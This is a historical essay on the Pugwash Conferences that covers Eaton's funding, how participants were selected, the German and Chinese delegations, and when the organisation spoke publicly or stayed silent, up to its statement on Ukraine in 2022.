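Rabinowitch had complained about Eaton's publicity since November 1957, but a complaint from Edith Russell, Bertrand Russell's wife, moved the committee to act. In May 1960 she read the proceedings of the Baden conference, in which Eaton's office had called him the "founder of the Pugwash movement". She asked Rotblat to send every participant a statement of the facts. Because Pugwash had accepted free secretarial help, its funder's employees were writing its official record.

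The Continuing Committee met in London from 21 to 23 June. Members noted that Eaton's statements were making it difficult to get money from American foundations, and Rotblat said it was time to weaken the relationship. They did not want to do it abruptly, because they feared Eaton's influence with the press and with officials, and Powell wanted to avoid "any formal break". They agreed to write a true history of Pugwash and to limit Eaton's part in the next conference, in Moscow. They also agreed that Pavlichenko would take over Royon's secretarial role. (This was the same Pavlichenko who was probably reporting to the KGB, so the change was an odd way to protect Pugwash's reputation in America.)

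The two Soviet members thought their colleagues were making too much of the matter. Topchiev said that a good public relations officer could correct any false impressions. He added that Eaton was highly regarded in the Soviet Union and that it would be impossible not to invite him to Moscow. Skobeltsyn observed that if Eaton misrepresented the movement, so did its leaders, who described their meetings as conferences of scientists when this was not always strictly true. Both men could more easily stay calm because, as Sachse points out, they had no troublesome press to deal with at home.

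The American members were under much more pressure, because a presidential campaign was under way and several scientists had withdrawn from the Moscow conference for fear of attacks at home. At an emergency meeting on 10 September, the committee agreed that the conference, due to open in November, would separate "participants" from "honorary guests", and that nobody would issue publicity there without consulting the committee.

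Three days later United Press International quoted Eaton as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Brown, Glass and Rabinowitch, the committee's three American members, decided to wait no longer and published a letter in the *Washington Post* on 24 September, and soon afterwards in the *New York Herald Tribune*, *Science* and Rabinowitch's own *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They wrote that scientists had initiated, planned and directed the conferences, and that the Soviet group had offered to host because all the earlier meetings had taken place in the West. They also objected to Eaton's "increasingly active and controversial role in political affairs". In future he could attend only as a guest and would not sponsor any more conferences.

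The three Americans also wanted to change the name, since "Pugwash" still referred to Eaton's summer meetings as well as to theirs. In June the committee had considered and set aside "The Russell–Einstein Union of Scientists", and in November Topchiev warned against raising the subject in Moscow. Wayland Young, the new public relations officer, tried and failed to introduce "Conferences on Science and World Affairs". In 1962 the London conference combined that name with "Pugwash" and let each national group choose how to shorten it. The British group used the full name, and the Americans left out "Pugwash".

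Rotblat published the official history the same year. He traced Pugwash to the atomic scientists' movement of the 1940s and denied any connection with the Thinkers' Lodge meetings. He presented Eaton as one of several possible funders, and implied that Eaton had broken a promise to pay anonymously and leave the scientists alone. Zaidi thinks Rotblat was deliberately trying to keep Eaton's ideas out of the history. Rotblat was right that Eaton had not founded the scientists' conferences, but gave Eaton too little credit for how they worked.

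It is hard to say how much the break achieved. The Moscow conference went well, and advisers to Kennedy became regular participants soon afterwards, but Kennedy's election would have helped Pugwash in any case. Hostile critics ignored the letter, and Dodd's staff wrote about Eaton at length eight months after it appeared. In 1995, when Rotblat and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize, the conservative American group Eagle Forum was still attacking them over Eaton's "fawning attitude toward the Soviet Union", in *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*.

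### The price of independence

Pugwash had tried to manage without Eaton once before, at its Baden conference, where it took neither his money nor his staff. Rotblat later judged the conference less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". It also suffered from stalled official talks on a test ban and some very heated sessions. But later the same summer the scientists were back in Pugwash as Eaton's guests, with Royon running the office.

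The obvious alternative was a large American foundation, but in early 1960 the Ford Foundation refused to support Pugwash or a conference Pugwash was planning in India. Zaidi found two reasons in Rotblat's papers: Pugwash was "too political for Ford", partly because of Eaton's statements, and Eaton was thought to be giving enough already. Eaton had therefore helped make Pugwash look both disreputable and rich, although by then he was not providing all its money and it was finding little elsewhere.

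British donors were no easier to persuade. *BRACERS Record Detail for 132403* (2020), an entry in the Russell Archives catalogue, lists a draft appeal from July 1960 addressed to the Gulbenkian and Nuffield foundations, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust and the oil magnate Paul Getty, among others. A second entry records that Nuffield's trustees declined in October, about three weeks after the Americans had publicly given up Eaton, but gives no reason for the refusal.

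The American group had little money. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes its accounts from a study by Rubinson. In 1963 the group's leaders thought they needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 prices, but in most years they had roughly half that. In 1964 the group took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. In October 1965 it had $12,418 left and could count on another $5,000 from one foundation, but it faced $26,450 in coming expenses, leaving it about $9,000 short.

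The Ford Foundation rescued the American Pugwash group financially in 1965 and 1966, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. This was two-fifths of what the group had said it needed, and Eaton had paid close to the same share of the American fares to Vienna. The Americans still relied on one large donor, though now a respectable one. From 1966 the foundation's president was McGeorge Bundy, who as national security adviser had refused to send Pugwash the US president's greetings. A Soviet official could reasonably have thought Bundy's foundation no more neutral than Dodd had thought Eaton.

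The international organisation spread its costs more widely. Each national group sent the Continuing Committee an agreed sum every year, as Kraft and Sachse describe, and paid its own scientists' fares. No single donor could therefore close Pugwash by withdrawing, but a scientist without a well-funded group might have to stay at home. The committee tried to help with fares but was short of money, so fewer scientists came from distant countries. Pugwash went for years without a central office, and *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* quotes Rotblat as recalling that it "was run on a shoestring".

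### Secret money and the Congress for Cultural Freedom

Eaton's well-known financial support embarrassed Pugwash, but the Congress for Cultural Freedom got into trouble because hardly anybody knew who was funding it. Anti-communist intellectuals founded the Congress in West Berlin in 1950 to compete with the peace congresses that Moscow supported. It held conferences in many countries and published magazines, including *Encounter* in London. The CIA financed it through private foundations, and Michael Josselson, who ran its secretariat, was a CIA officer.

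The *New York Times* reported the CIA's connection to the Congress in April 1966. Early in 1967 *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had also funded the main American students' association, and in May a former CIA official, Thomas Braden, confirmed much of the story in an article defending such operations. He wrote that the agency had placed one agent in the Congress and another at *Encounter*. Two of *Encounter*'s editors, Stephen Spender and Frank Kermode, resigned, and so did Josselson. The Congress changed its name and carried on with money from the Ford Foundation, but it never regained its influence.

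Historians still disagree about how closely the CIA directed the Congress. Many of its writers were clearly saying what they thought, but after 1967 they could not easily prove it. Readers now doubted work published years before, even by people who had known nothing about the money. Eaton did less damage of this kind because anyone who distrusted him could take his role into account from the start.

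Scientists also took part in covertly funded work. The Congress held a conference on science and freedom in Hamburg in 1953 and later started *Minerva*, a journal about science and government. In *Freedom's Laboratory* (2018), the historian Audra Wolfe describes such activities as part of a wider American campaign to use science as propaganda. The campaign promoted an image of science as objective, international and free of politics, in contrast to science under communism. Scientists helped openly and secretly, and some did not know they were helping.

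Wolfe's work is awkward for Pugwash because the founders relied on the belief that scientists could put politics aside, and the American government was promoting much the same belief for political reasons. This is not evidence that the CIA paid for Pugwash, but it makes Feld's worry in 1967 that people would think the CIA was using Pugwash look less fanciful than Dodd's suspicions of the American participants. In February 1963 Wayland Young had published an article about Pugwash in *Encounter*. He had no obvious way of knowing that the CIA was funding the magazine, but four years later a critic could have used the article to suggest a link between Pugwash and the CIA.

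### Four funding problems

A funder can damage a dialogue by controlling its agenda. Eaton, who was paying Pugwash's bills, tried to influence its agenda. He wanted it to bring in humanist thinkers from outside science, proposed a committee of Canadian businessmen and journalists to speak up for it, and pressed its leaders to endorse Khrushchev's disarmament plan, which they refused to do. Rabinowitch told him in 1960 that the scientists disliked being treated as a "base-ball team" that he owned. Eaton did not get his way on any of these points, because the Continuing Committee decided who came and what they discussed. He chose the village but otherwise had little control.

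Public association with a funder can do harm even when the funder controls nothing. Russell and Rotblat foresaw this danger and made separation a condition of taking Eaton's money, but they could not enforce it. Although they could keep him from setting the programme, they could not stop him from giving interviews, or stop reporters from preferring a talkative millionaire to a carefully worded conference statement.

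Anonymous funding avoids public association with a funder, but it exposes a dialogue to charges of secrecy. If Eaton had kept the promise that Rotblat's history attributes to him and paid without telling anyone, Pugwash would have had fewer bad headlines in 1958. But if Dodd's investigators had then discovered that a friend of Khrushchev was secretly paying for the conferences, they would have had a much stronger case than the one they published. Openness is safer, even if naming a funder immediately reduces trust in the dialogue, an effect that experiments can test.

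Dependence on one source makes each of these problems harder to deal with. In June 1960 the committee knew what it wanted to do about Eaton but hesitated, partly for fear of making an enemy of him. Having several funders helps only if the other side does not see them as all alike. Five American foundations would have protected Pugwash against the loss of any one grant, but in Moscow they might still have looked like a single American sponsor. Contributions from national groups were better in this respect, though the Soviet group's money came from the state that chose and instructed its delegates.

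Raising money from many sources also takes time, and most donors want visible results. In his book on track II, Jones describes the mismatch between funders who look for measurable results and dialogues whose effects are hard to trace and may take years to appear. An organiser therefore needs a variety of funders who will keep paying for meetings that produce no announcement.

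## Who is invited, who chooses them, and for whom do they speak?

Pugwash's Continuing Committee decided whom to invite to each conference, often on the recommendation of someone who had already attended. An invitation one year did not guarantee another the next. Pugwash had no formal membership, so anyone who had been to a conference counted as a "Pugwashite", and by 1967 there were about 430 of them. Rotblat wrote in 1962 that participants came "representing nobody but ourselves".

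The committee chose every guest, which protected Pugwash from people who might have joined in large numbers for a political purpose. It also made the committee responsible for the balance of every meeting, so anyone who wondered whose side Pugwash was on had good reason to ask who sat on the committee.

### Who did the inviting

Kraft and Sachse give the committee's make-up at three dates.

| | Britain | United States | Soviet Union | Others |
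|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 3 (Russell, Powell, Rotblat) | 1 (Rabinowitch) | 1 (Skobeltsyn) | None |
| 1958 | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| 1962 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 from Eastern Europe, 1 from Western Europe, 1 from India or Japan |

The 1958 arrangement gave equal numbers to the three countries that then had nuclear weapons, but not to the two blocs, since six of the nine members came from NATO countries. Even so, Soviet scientists now had as many votes as the Americans on the venue, the programme and the guests, and neither group could easily complain afterwards that the other had filled the meeting with its own supporters. The members also got to know one another well, and Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Topchiev. The committee did much of its business by letter and telephone, or in private conversations on planes and trains. Its minutes often list little more than the agenda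 points, so it is hard to tell how often members disagreed about whom to invite.

Scientists from other countries had no seat until 1962. Kraft (2020), in *Confronting the German Problem*, quotes a West German report's complaint that the Americans and Soviets had dominated the discussions at that year's conferences in Cambridge and London, with some British involvement, while the smaller nations had played a marginal part. Western Europeans had set up their own group in 1959. Ten to fifteen of them met in Geneva about twice a year, and from 1961 they invited colleagues from Eastern Europe and the non-aligned countries. Women were rare at every level. Ruth Adams, in *Reflections 1957-2003*, recalls that she went to the first conference as a kind of "administrator-coordinator", a position that women often filled at the time. She later served twice as editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

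### National groups without a constitution

In 1958 the committee asked scientists to form sponsoring bodies in their own countries. There were ten of these national groups by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. They ran their own activities, but each had to send the committee an annual report and its financial contribution. In a memorandum from about 1962, Rotblat made their independence conditional on their acting in ways "consistent with the chief criteria of Pugwash".

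The groups differed a good deal, because each had to get along with its own government. In the Eastern bloc they worked under the national academies of sciences. The West German group belonged to a new association of socially concerned scientists. The Max Planck Society, the country's leading research organisation, kept its distance, partly because some of its senior members had already angered the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, by criticising his nuclear policy in 1957. The Austrian group excluded communists until the late 1960s, according to Silke Fengler's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's volume, and was closer to its government than groups elsewhere in Western Europe. Because of these differences, suspicious observers in either bloc could find a national group that seemed to confirm their suspicions.

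Pugwash's leaders occasionally discussed registering it as a non-governmental organisation (NGO), but they always decided against it until 1991, when Pugwash registered with the United Nations as an international NGO. Opponents had argued that NGO status would reduce its independence, interfere with its informal way of working and slow its response to a crisis. Before 1991, informality let the leaders make discreet approaches that a more formal body might have had to record and approve. But it also meant that outsiders could not look up the rules for deciding whom to invite. Rotblat called the early Pugwash "amorphous in its structure" and admitted that the committee had worked for a time without any well-defined rules.

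### Balance and image

Senior American and British members tried to recruit Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including people with ties to the establishment, whose presence made the claim to neutrality more believable. By the early 1960s participants included Wiesner, Cockcroft and the Harvard strategist Henry Kissinger. When an interviewer in 1995 called the participants "peaceniks", Adams objected that they held very diverse views and that many wanted only to control nuclear weapons, not abolish them. She made an exception for Rotblat. Adams was defending old colleagues, but the presence of men like Kissinger supports her claim.

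The organisers treated Eric Burhop very differently. He had done much of the work for the Delhi meeting that never took place and then for the conference in Nova Scotia, and in May 1957 he telegraphed Moscow for the names of the Soviet scientists, but he was not on the list of participants. When another left-wing British scientist dropped out, Joliot-Curie and his colleague Pierre Biquard pressed for Burhop to go, and Russell and Rotblat agreed to take him as part of the technical support team. His name did not appear on the closing statement, and the official count of 22 participants includes only two from Britain, Powell and Rotblat.

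Burhop told Biquard that November that he alone had decided to leave his name out. In a letter that Geoffrey Roberts quotes in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, he explained that his name beside Powell's would have made the British delegation look "very left-wing and unrepresentative of British science". He was probably right, since both men were senior figures in the World Federation of Scientific Workers. But he wrote that he was "very uncertain" how much they were justified in belittling the Federation's role to get a broad conference. Rabinowitch's published account of the conference had named several organisations but not the Federation.

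Inviting a conservative physicist or a government adviser changes the discussion, whereas leaving Burhop's name off the list changed only what outsiders knew about it and gave a hostile investigator something to find. The organisers' best defence is that if they had ignored appearances, there might have been no balance to protect. Rotblat had refused even £500 from the Federation for the Delhi meeting because he believed that any mention of it would keep away the Americans, or at least Rabinowitch. That argument justifies refusing the Federation's money, and perhaps leaving Burhop at home, but it is a weaker reason for taking him along and not counting him. The Austrian group's ban on communists had a different drawback, because it made the group less representative in order to make it more respectable.

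In the early 1960s the committee also came to find Russell, Pauling and Szilard troublesome, each for different reasons, and all three became less involved. It is difficult to tell how far the committee pushed them out and how far they withdrew on their own. Russell, for one, was about ninety and had many other commitments. But all three were famous for acting in their own names, as might be expected of people who represented only themselves. The committee had the same difficulty with them as with Eaton, because newspaper readers could easily mistake a well-known participant's opinions for those of Pugwash.

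### Two Germanies

Rotblat later described the committee's policy on Germany as accepting the country's division "with reluctance" and treating the East with "full equality". The committee invited scientists from both states, but by 1962 West Germans had been to eight of the ten conferences and East Germans to two, in Austria and Moscow. West Germany did not recognise East Germany and tried to isolate it under the Hallstein Doctrine, and NATO countries did not accept East German passports.

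Three East Germans hoped to attend the London conference in September 1962: the chemist Günther Rienäcker and the physicists Heinz Barwich and Max Steenbeck. The Western allies' travel office in Berlin refused them the necessary papers, while seven West Germans took part. Rienäcker complained that even when the office did issue a travel document, it gave an East German's nationality as "presumed German". The West was not necessarily to blame for every absence, though. Barwich had also missed the 1961 conference in Vermont, and the historian Paul Maddrell, whom Kraft cites, thinks that East Berlin stopped him because it suspected him of spying. (By Maddrell's account he was indeed passing information to the CIA, and he defected in 1964.)

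Until then the committee had paid little attention to the problem, and its minutes rarely mention East Germany. It was Germans who pressed for change. Werner Kliefoth, a West German physicist, told Rotblat in November 1962 that no German on either side could arrange direct contact, and suggested that Austrians, Yugoslavs or Poles do it for them. In December he talked to Steenbeck at Max Born's eightieth birthday party in Göttingen, and then proposed holding future conferences in neutral countries. The following March the European group brought Steenbeck together in Geneva with Kliefoth and another West German physicist, Gerd Burkhardt. Those at the meeting recommended choosing places that raised no visa difficulties, and the committee agreed. The next three conferences took place in Yugoslavia, India and Czechoslovakia, all open to East Germans. But the committee also wanted to balance venues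 between East and West, and when it met in Venice in 1965 the visa difficulties returned.

Burkhardt and Steenbeck also agreed in Geneva to write a paper together for the Dubrovnik conference that September. It had a common introduction and shared conclusions, and separate passages giving each man's view of partition, reunification, disarmament in Central Europe and Berlin. They agreed, for example, that reunification would have to wait until the East-West conflict had eased. Rotblat asked them to mark their differences clearly and to put both names on the whole paper, because he feared some people would read only one half.

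The format dealt well with the problem of balance, since neither man had to pretend to agree and neither had the last word, but it could not make them equally free. Burkhardt accused his own government of keeping alive the illusion that Germany might recover its former eastern territories. Kraft detects hints of self-criticism on both sides, but in the passages she quotes, Steenbeck attacks only Bonn. The East German Pugwash group, newly formed under the Academy of Sciences, planned to discuss Steenbeck's paper before the conference. Steenbeck did not go to Dubrovnik. Rienäcker, whom the ruling party trusted, went in his place, for reasons that remain unclear. Rotblat told Burkhardt that the change was "from many points of view, a pity".

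The new European influence changed what Pugwash said as well as who came. At Dubrovnik, a working group that included both East and West Germans called for a zone without nuclear weapons in Central Europe, an idea Adenauer detested. Reports from Karlovy Vary the next year were also sharply critical of the Western alliance, and Western critics took this as a sign of too much Eastern influence. They may have been partly right, but Dutch and Austrian scientists were also pressing Pugwash to take up the German question, and people who lived where the superpowers were likely to fight had previously had little say.

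In 1965 Europeans set up a study group on European security, in which scholars from twelve countries, including Germans from both states, worked together. The committee became worried about the group's autonomy and the growing dominance of Eastern Europeans, and closed it in 1968.

### China leaves and returns

The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference in 1957 and led a delegation to Moscow in 1960. No Chinese scientist came to another conference for twenty-five years.

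Gordon Barrett, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, uses Chinese foreign ministry files to trace China's withdrawal from Pugwash. Officials in Beijing had turned against Pugwash before the Moscow conference. They thought that Soviet, American and British interests dominated it, and that it was less sympathetic to China than other international organisations were. Barrett remarks that it was not left-wing enough for them, or was left-wing in the wrong way. They sent a delegation to Moscow only to keep up an appearance of unity with the Soviet Union, and that reason disappeared as the two countries fell out. China was also starting work on its own atomic bomb.

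The officials had a point about who dominated Pugwash. Since 1958 the committee had divided its seats among only the three countries they named. The break with Eaton, who had publicly attacked American policy towards China, confirmed their view. The American members had dropped him to show that Pugwash was not pro-communist, but as late as 1962 Chinese officials were citing the efforts to get rid of him as evidence of "reactionary" American influence.

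The committee kept sending invitations, which went unanswered. In 1965 some of its friends tried to arrange a meeting without mentioning Pugwash. Dorothy Hodgkin, an Oxford chemist with good contacts in China and Ghana, sounded out the Chinese ambassador in Ghana and Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, about a small meeting in Accra, to be organised by the Ghana Academy of Sciences. The committee agreed, but a coup overthrew Nkrumah in February 1966 and ended the plan. Barrett doubts that it would have worked anyway. Chinese officials would have recognised the people behind it, and would not have wanted to discuss China's bomb or the war in Vietnam with scientists from the nuclear powers.

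China's absence also left it open to attack by its rivals inside Pugwash. In February 1979, after Chinese troops had invaded Vietnam, the chairman of the Soviet Pugwash group, Moisei Markov, urged the leaders to appeal directly to the Chinese government, whose beliefs he called completely at odds with what Pugwash stood for. Hodgkin, by then president of Pugwash, and her colleagues did not want to be used in the quarrel. They proposed private talks in London between Chinese, Vietnamese, Soviet and American scientists. The talks never happened because the Chinese and Vietnamese set incompatible conditions, but the leaders had at least avoided taking Moscow's side against a country that was not there to respond.

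Zhou's letters in these years passed through official hands, and in 1977 he declined an invitation in much the same political language he was using in the Chinese press. He could say more in person. On 13 July 1979 he took aside Martin Kaplan, the secretary general of Pugwash, in the canteen of the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva, on the pretext of explaining that he was too busy to meet. They talked for less than eight minutes. According to Kaplan's notes, Zhou said that China's return would now cause great difficulties for the host country and for Pugwash, but that China might soon come back to one of the large conferences.

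China's return to Pugwash took another six years. By 1985 Beijing's relations with Moscow were improving, and it was running a peace campaign ahead of the United Nations' International Year of Peace. Zhou went to that year's conference in Campinas, Brazil, with a physicist who had worked on the Chinese hydrogen bomb and a representative of an association linked to the Communist Party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, Zhou talked mostly about Chinese policy, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and its negotiations with Britain over Hong Kong. Pugwash gave him a seat on its governing council, and it held a meeting in Beijing in 1991. The years of patient contact probably made China's return easier and helped it last, but Beijing chose the timing for its own reasons.

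### Speaking as an individual

"Representing nobody but ourselves" worked as a rule of procedure. Participants could speak without committing their governments or making them answer for what was said. Burkhardt and Steenbeck could therefore put their names to one paper when their states had no official relations.

It was much less accurate as an account of how participants were chosen. Communist states chose and briefed their delegates, and could influence a discussion that way without dictating what anyone said. Western governments had some of the same power, and used it when they kept the East Germans out of London. They had less control over their own scientists. Burkhardt criticised the West German government at conferences and in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and was still able to attend. When State Department officials hinted that the American group would find more favour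 in Washington if it restrained its Soviet colleagues, the group did not comply. Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, concludes that the Americans were willing to lose political influence to stay independent. A Soviet or Chinese group that defied its government in the same way would probably not have been allowed to attend the next conference.

A listener therefore had to consider what a speaker risked by making a remark. Zhou's speech in Brazil mainly showed what Beijing wanted foreigners to hear. His remarks in the canteen were more revealing, because he went to some trouble to hide the conversation. Even then, Kaplan could not be sure that Zhou was speaking only for himself, since a government can also use a private chat to send a message it may later want to deny.

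Pugwash could honestly promise that nobody's words would bind a government, but Rotblat's phrase also seemed to promise that everyone was free to say what they thought, which Pugwash could not guarantee.

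## What should such an organisation say in public, and when should it stay silent?

Scientists at a Pugwash conference could say they spoke only for themselves, but a statement in Pugwash's name seemed to represent everyone who took part. Some participants could lose their passports or careers if their governments disliked the statement. The leaders therefore had to decide how much of what was agreed they could safely publish.

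### Rabinowitch's case for restraint

In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed to the United Nations that all states disarm completely within four years. Eaton, who was still an important funder of Pugwash, telegraphed Russell and then every member of the Continuing Committee, suggesting the "immediate issuance of a statement endorsing the Khrushchev proposals".

Rabinowitch wrote back to refuse. He told Eaton that Pugwash needed "self-restraint in public statements", especially where people could read them as support for one side in the world conflict. He saw no other basis for bringing all scientists together. In a letter to Russell he added that Pugwash would lose its distinctive strength if it backed particular policies. He thought a political statement would win brief publicity without changing events, whereas patient work might make Pugwash an important force over many years. He also thought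 the proposal unrealistic, because states would disarm only after they had learned to cooperate.

That last reason fits poorly with the others, because if Pugwash should never endorse a government's plan, it did not matter whether Khrushchev's was realistic. Rabinowitch distrusted the Soviet Union and shared the common American view that arms control had to advance in small steps, so both his doctrine and his politics gave him reason not to endorse the plan. An American proposal that he admired would have been a better test of the doctrine.

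Eaton thought that scientists had a duty to speak. In 1958 he asked the Americans at a Pugwash conference to urge their colleagues to "raise their voices boldly and loudly". One could add, in support of his view, that staying silent also favours one side. Moscow wanted a sweeping promise to disarm, Washington wanted inspection first, and both were building more weapons. Scientists who said nothing about the sweeping promise left the American position unchallenged. Western policymakers mostly dismissed calls for complete disarmament as propaganda, so restraint did Pugwash no harm in Washington.

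Silence does have the effects the objection describes, but that does not mean Pugwash should have endorsed the plan. Soviet scientists kept coming after Pugwash refused, and their Academy hosted the next conference. The Americans might have been less patient with an endorsement. Rabinowitch had warned Eaton in 1957 that the Americans were anxious not to show too much support for Soviet policy, and the State Department's anger over the Karlovy Vary conference in 1964 suggests that they had reason to worry. Restraint may have done more harm in Beijing, where officials already found Pugwash less sympathetic than other international bodies.

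### What Pugwash did publish

Pugwash was never silent about nuclear weapons. In their 1957 closing statement, the participants called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests. The Vienna Declaration of September 1958, which Rabinowitch and Rotblat took through several drafts, went much further. Kraft and Sachse describe its seven parts. The first four covered the need to end wars, the requirements for ending the arms race, what a world war would mean, and the hazards of bomb tests. The other three covered international scientific cooperation, technology in the service of peace, and the responsibilities of scientists.

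The declaration put the abolition of war first and did not make disarmament an overall aim. The participants held that arms could be reduced only in a "climate of mutual trust", which they acknowledged did not yet exist. They also left out the condemnation of American and British action in the Middle East that Moscow had wanted. A year before Khrushchev's speech, Pugwash had thus taken a position on the question he raised, and it was closer to Washington's than to his. Rabinowitch's restraint did not require neutrality. Pugwash could hold political views that its own scientists had reached through argument, but it would not endorse a government's plan.

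The leaders chose their words with similar care. As Kraft and Sachse explain, many people in the West regarded "peace" as a slogan of Soviet propaganda, largely because of campaigns like those of the World Peace Council. The word still appears in the declaration, and in December 1957 Rotblat privately hoped that Pugwash would become a "strong force for peace". But the leaders avoided presenting Pugwash as part of a peace movement, which would have put off scientists such as Siegbahn before they read any further.

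Heads of government received the full proceedings of the early conferences, while newspaper readers saw only a short agreed statement. This suited an organisation that wanted to influence policy quietly, but it gave outsiders reason to wonder what the proceedings contained.

Pugwash's leaders came to doubt that agreeing on a statement was worth the time it took. In January 1979 Pugwash reported in its newsletter that the Executive Committee could not agree on how far the organisation should "go public" (Pugwash, 1979). By July 1981 its recent meetings had stopped trying to produce a comprehensive statement from all participants, which Pugwash called an "often sterile task" (Pugwash, 1981). A statement on a narrower subject could work better. The August 1980 conference at Breukelen in the Netherlands issued a special statement on the medical consequences of nuclear war, which received wide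 media coverage in many countries, according to Pugwash's newsletter of January 1981. Scientists had obvious authority on that subject, and no government could easily claim the statement as its own.

### Closed doors

Before the first conference, Szilard feared that the Russians would recite their government's published views and that the Americans would then have to do the same. In *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted in August 1957, he found the informal conversations more revealing than the formal sessions, because a man could listen and reply with a frown or a smile "without having to say anything". The Continuing Committee later planned for such conversations by applying the Chatham House Rule and setting aside small private rooms at conference venues, so that participants could try out an idea without seeing it attributed to them in a newspaper.

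The same rule hid the best evidence against Pugwash's critics. If Dodd's staff suggested that the Americans had been naive, the Americans could not publish a transcript of the quarrels in Moscow to show otherwise.

Biologists, by contrast, admitted journalists when they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Journalists made up more than a tenth of those present. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the organisers, later argued that their presence made the conclusions more legitimate, because reporters could describe and criticise the arguments behind them. Berg was judging his own meeting, and nobody can know how the public would have received the same conclusions from a closed one. But his reasoning fits the suspicion he faced, that scientists would go easy on their own research, because people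 who suspect self-interest can be reassured by watching the argument. At Pugwash the suspicion was of disloyalty, and a Soviet physicist quoted in the press as disagreeing with Moscow might have lost permission to travel.

An organiser can keep remarks confidential while disclosing who attended. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends the Chatham House Rule for meetings between American and Chinese experts, but warns that secrecy about attendance may reduce a dialogue's credibility. It suggests announcing only some of the names as a possible compromise. Pugwash has usually been more open, printing lists of participants in its newsletters. Its discussions are still held behind closed doors, according to the Russian science news site Scientific Russia, but participants tell journalists afterwards which subjects they discussed. Pugwash's *Conference Program*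 for its 2025 conference in Hiroshima also lists open sessions and a press conference.

### Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan

Rabinowitch's rule was easiest to follow when the question was whether to praise a proposal. It was harder to follow when a participant's government invaded another country, because refusing to comment could look like consent.

After Soviet-led forces entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Russell, who was no longer active in Pugwash, responded publicly through other organisations. He addressed the invasion through War Resisters' International, a pacifist organisation, in *Statement by Bertrand Russell on the situation in Czechoslovakia* (Russell, 1968). The following February, his foundation held an international conference on the invasion's causes and consequences. *Czechoslovakia* (Coates and Russell, 1969) introduces the conference papers.

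Pugwash's Executive Committee met in Moscow at about the same time. Its official position on the invasion is hard to establish, but it drew up the agenda for a conference in the Soviet resort of Sochi later that year. Feld told his American colleagues in a letter of 7 March 1969 that the Moscow meeting had been useful on the whole (archive file *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*). Individual members could still criticise Moscow, as Doty did, while the organisation kept its Soviet hosts.

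Pugwash also kept meeting after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The newsletter Pugwash (1980) lists a workshop in Geneva on nuclear forces in Europe on 19 and 20 January, and by April the committee was preparing for about 125 people at Breukelen, according to Pugwash's next newsletter. The American academy of sciences, by contrast, suspended exchanges over Moscow's treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The record of a congressional hearing on 31 January, House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), includes remarks on a bill to limit such exchanges. By continuing to meet, Pugwash kept a channel open on nuclear weapons when few others were available, but anyone who wanted scientists to penalise Moscow could fairly complain that Pugwash had not.

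### Ukraine

Two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Pugwash (2022) published a statement by its president, the Brazilian diplomat Sergio Duarte, and its secretary general, the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino. They wrote that the invasion "should be reversed" and called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of all foreign forces. They also proposed a settlement in which the Donbas would have autonomy within Ukraine, Ukraine would stay out of NATO, and sanctions on Russia would end once its troops had left. The settlement would also recognise Crimea as part of Russia because, they said, two referendums had supported this.

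Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, and the UN General Assembly had voted 100 to 11 that the referendum held there that year was invalid. A statement against the invasion therefore also granted Moscow one of its main territorial claims. It failed Rabinowitch's test because readers could take it as support for one side, and some used it that way. The Canadian website Socialist Project reprinted it under the heading *No to War, No to NATO in Ukraine*. The Russian Pugwash Committee reposted Pugwash's statement on 28 February, although it contained the word "invasion".

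Little published criticism of the statement seems to exist, but several national groups wrote about the war in very different terms:

- The German group had spoken first. In a joint press release of 25 February with the Federation of German Scientists, VDW (2022), it condemned an "unprovoked and illegitimate" attack.
- The Canadian Pugwash Group "strongly condemns" the attack in its statement of 1 March, which supports Ukrainians in defending their country and does not mention the leadership's plan.
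- The Argentine and Brazilian groups, in a declaration that Pugwash (2022) published in March, wrote that Russia's "military intervention" violated the UN Charter.
- The student and young Pugwash organisation, ISYP (2022), quoted the leadership's sentence about reversing the invasion and left out Crimea.

The Russian committee followed the position of the Academy to which it belongs. On 7 March the presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2022) wrote that years of confrontation had led to an "acute military conflict", without saying that Russia had invaded Ukraine. It urged foreign colleagues not to take positions dictated by politics. Three days earlier Russia had made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, so the wording is weak evidence of what the members privately thought. On the day of the invasion, other Russian scientists had placed responsibility for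 the war "entirely with Russia" in *An open letter from Russian scientists and science journalists against the war* (2022), published by the Committee of Concerned Scientists.

The European Leadership Network, a security policy group with Russian and Ukrainian members, tried limiting what it said in public about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its appeal of 3 March, *The Expert Dialogue on NATO-Russia risk reduction* (2022), called for an unconditional ceasefire and restraint over nuclear weapons, but did not assign blame or propose borders. Twenty-four Russians signed, including Alexander Nikitin, whom Pugwash's *Alexander Nikitin* (2013) lists as deputy chair of the Russian Pugwash Committee. The network's Ukrainian members would not sign unless the appeal made the ceasefire conditional on a full Russian withdrawal, and members from several other countries refused to sign any text that did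 not condemn the invasion. The network reported these refusals above the appeal and said that the signatories spoke for themselves.

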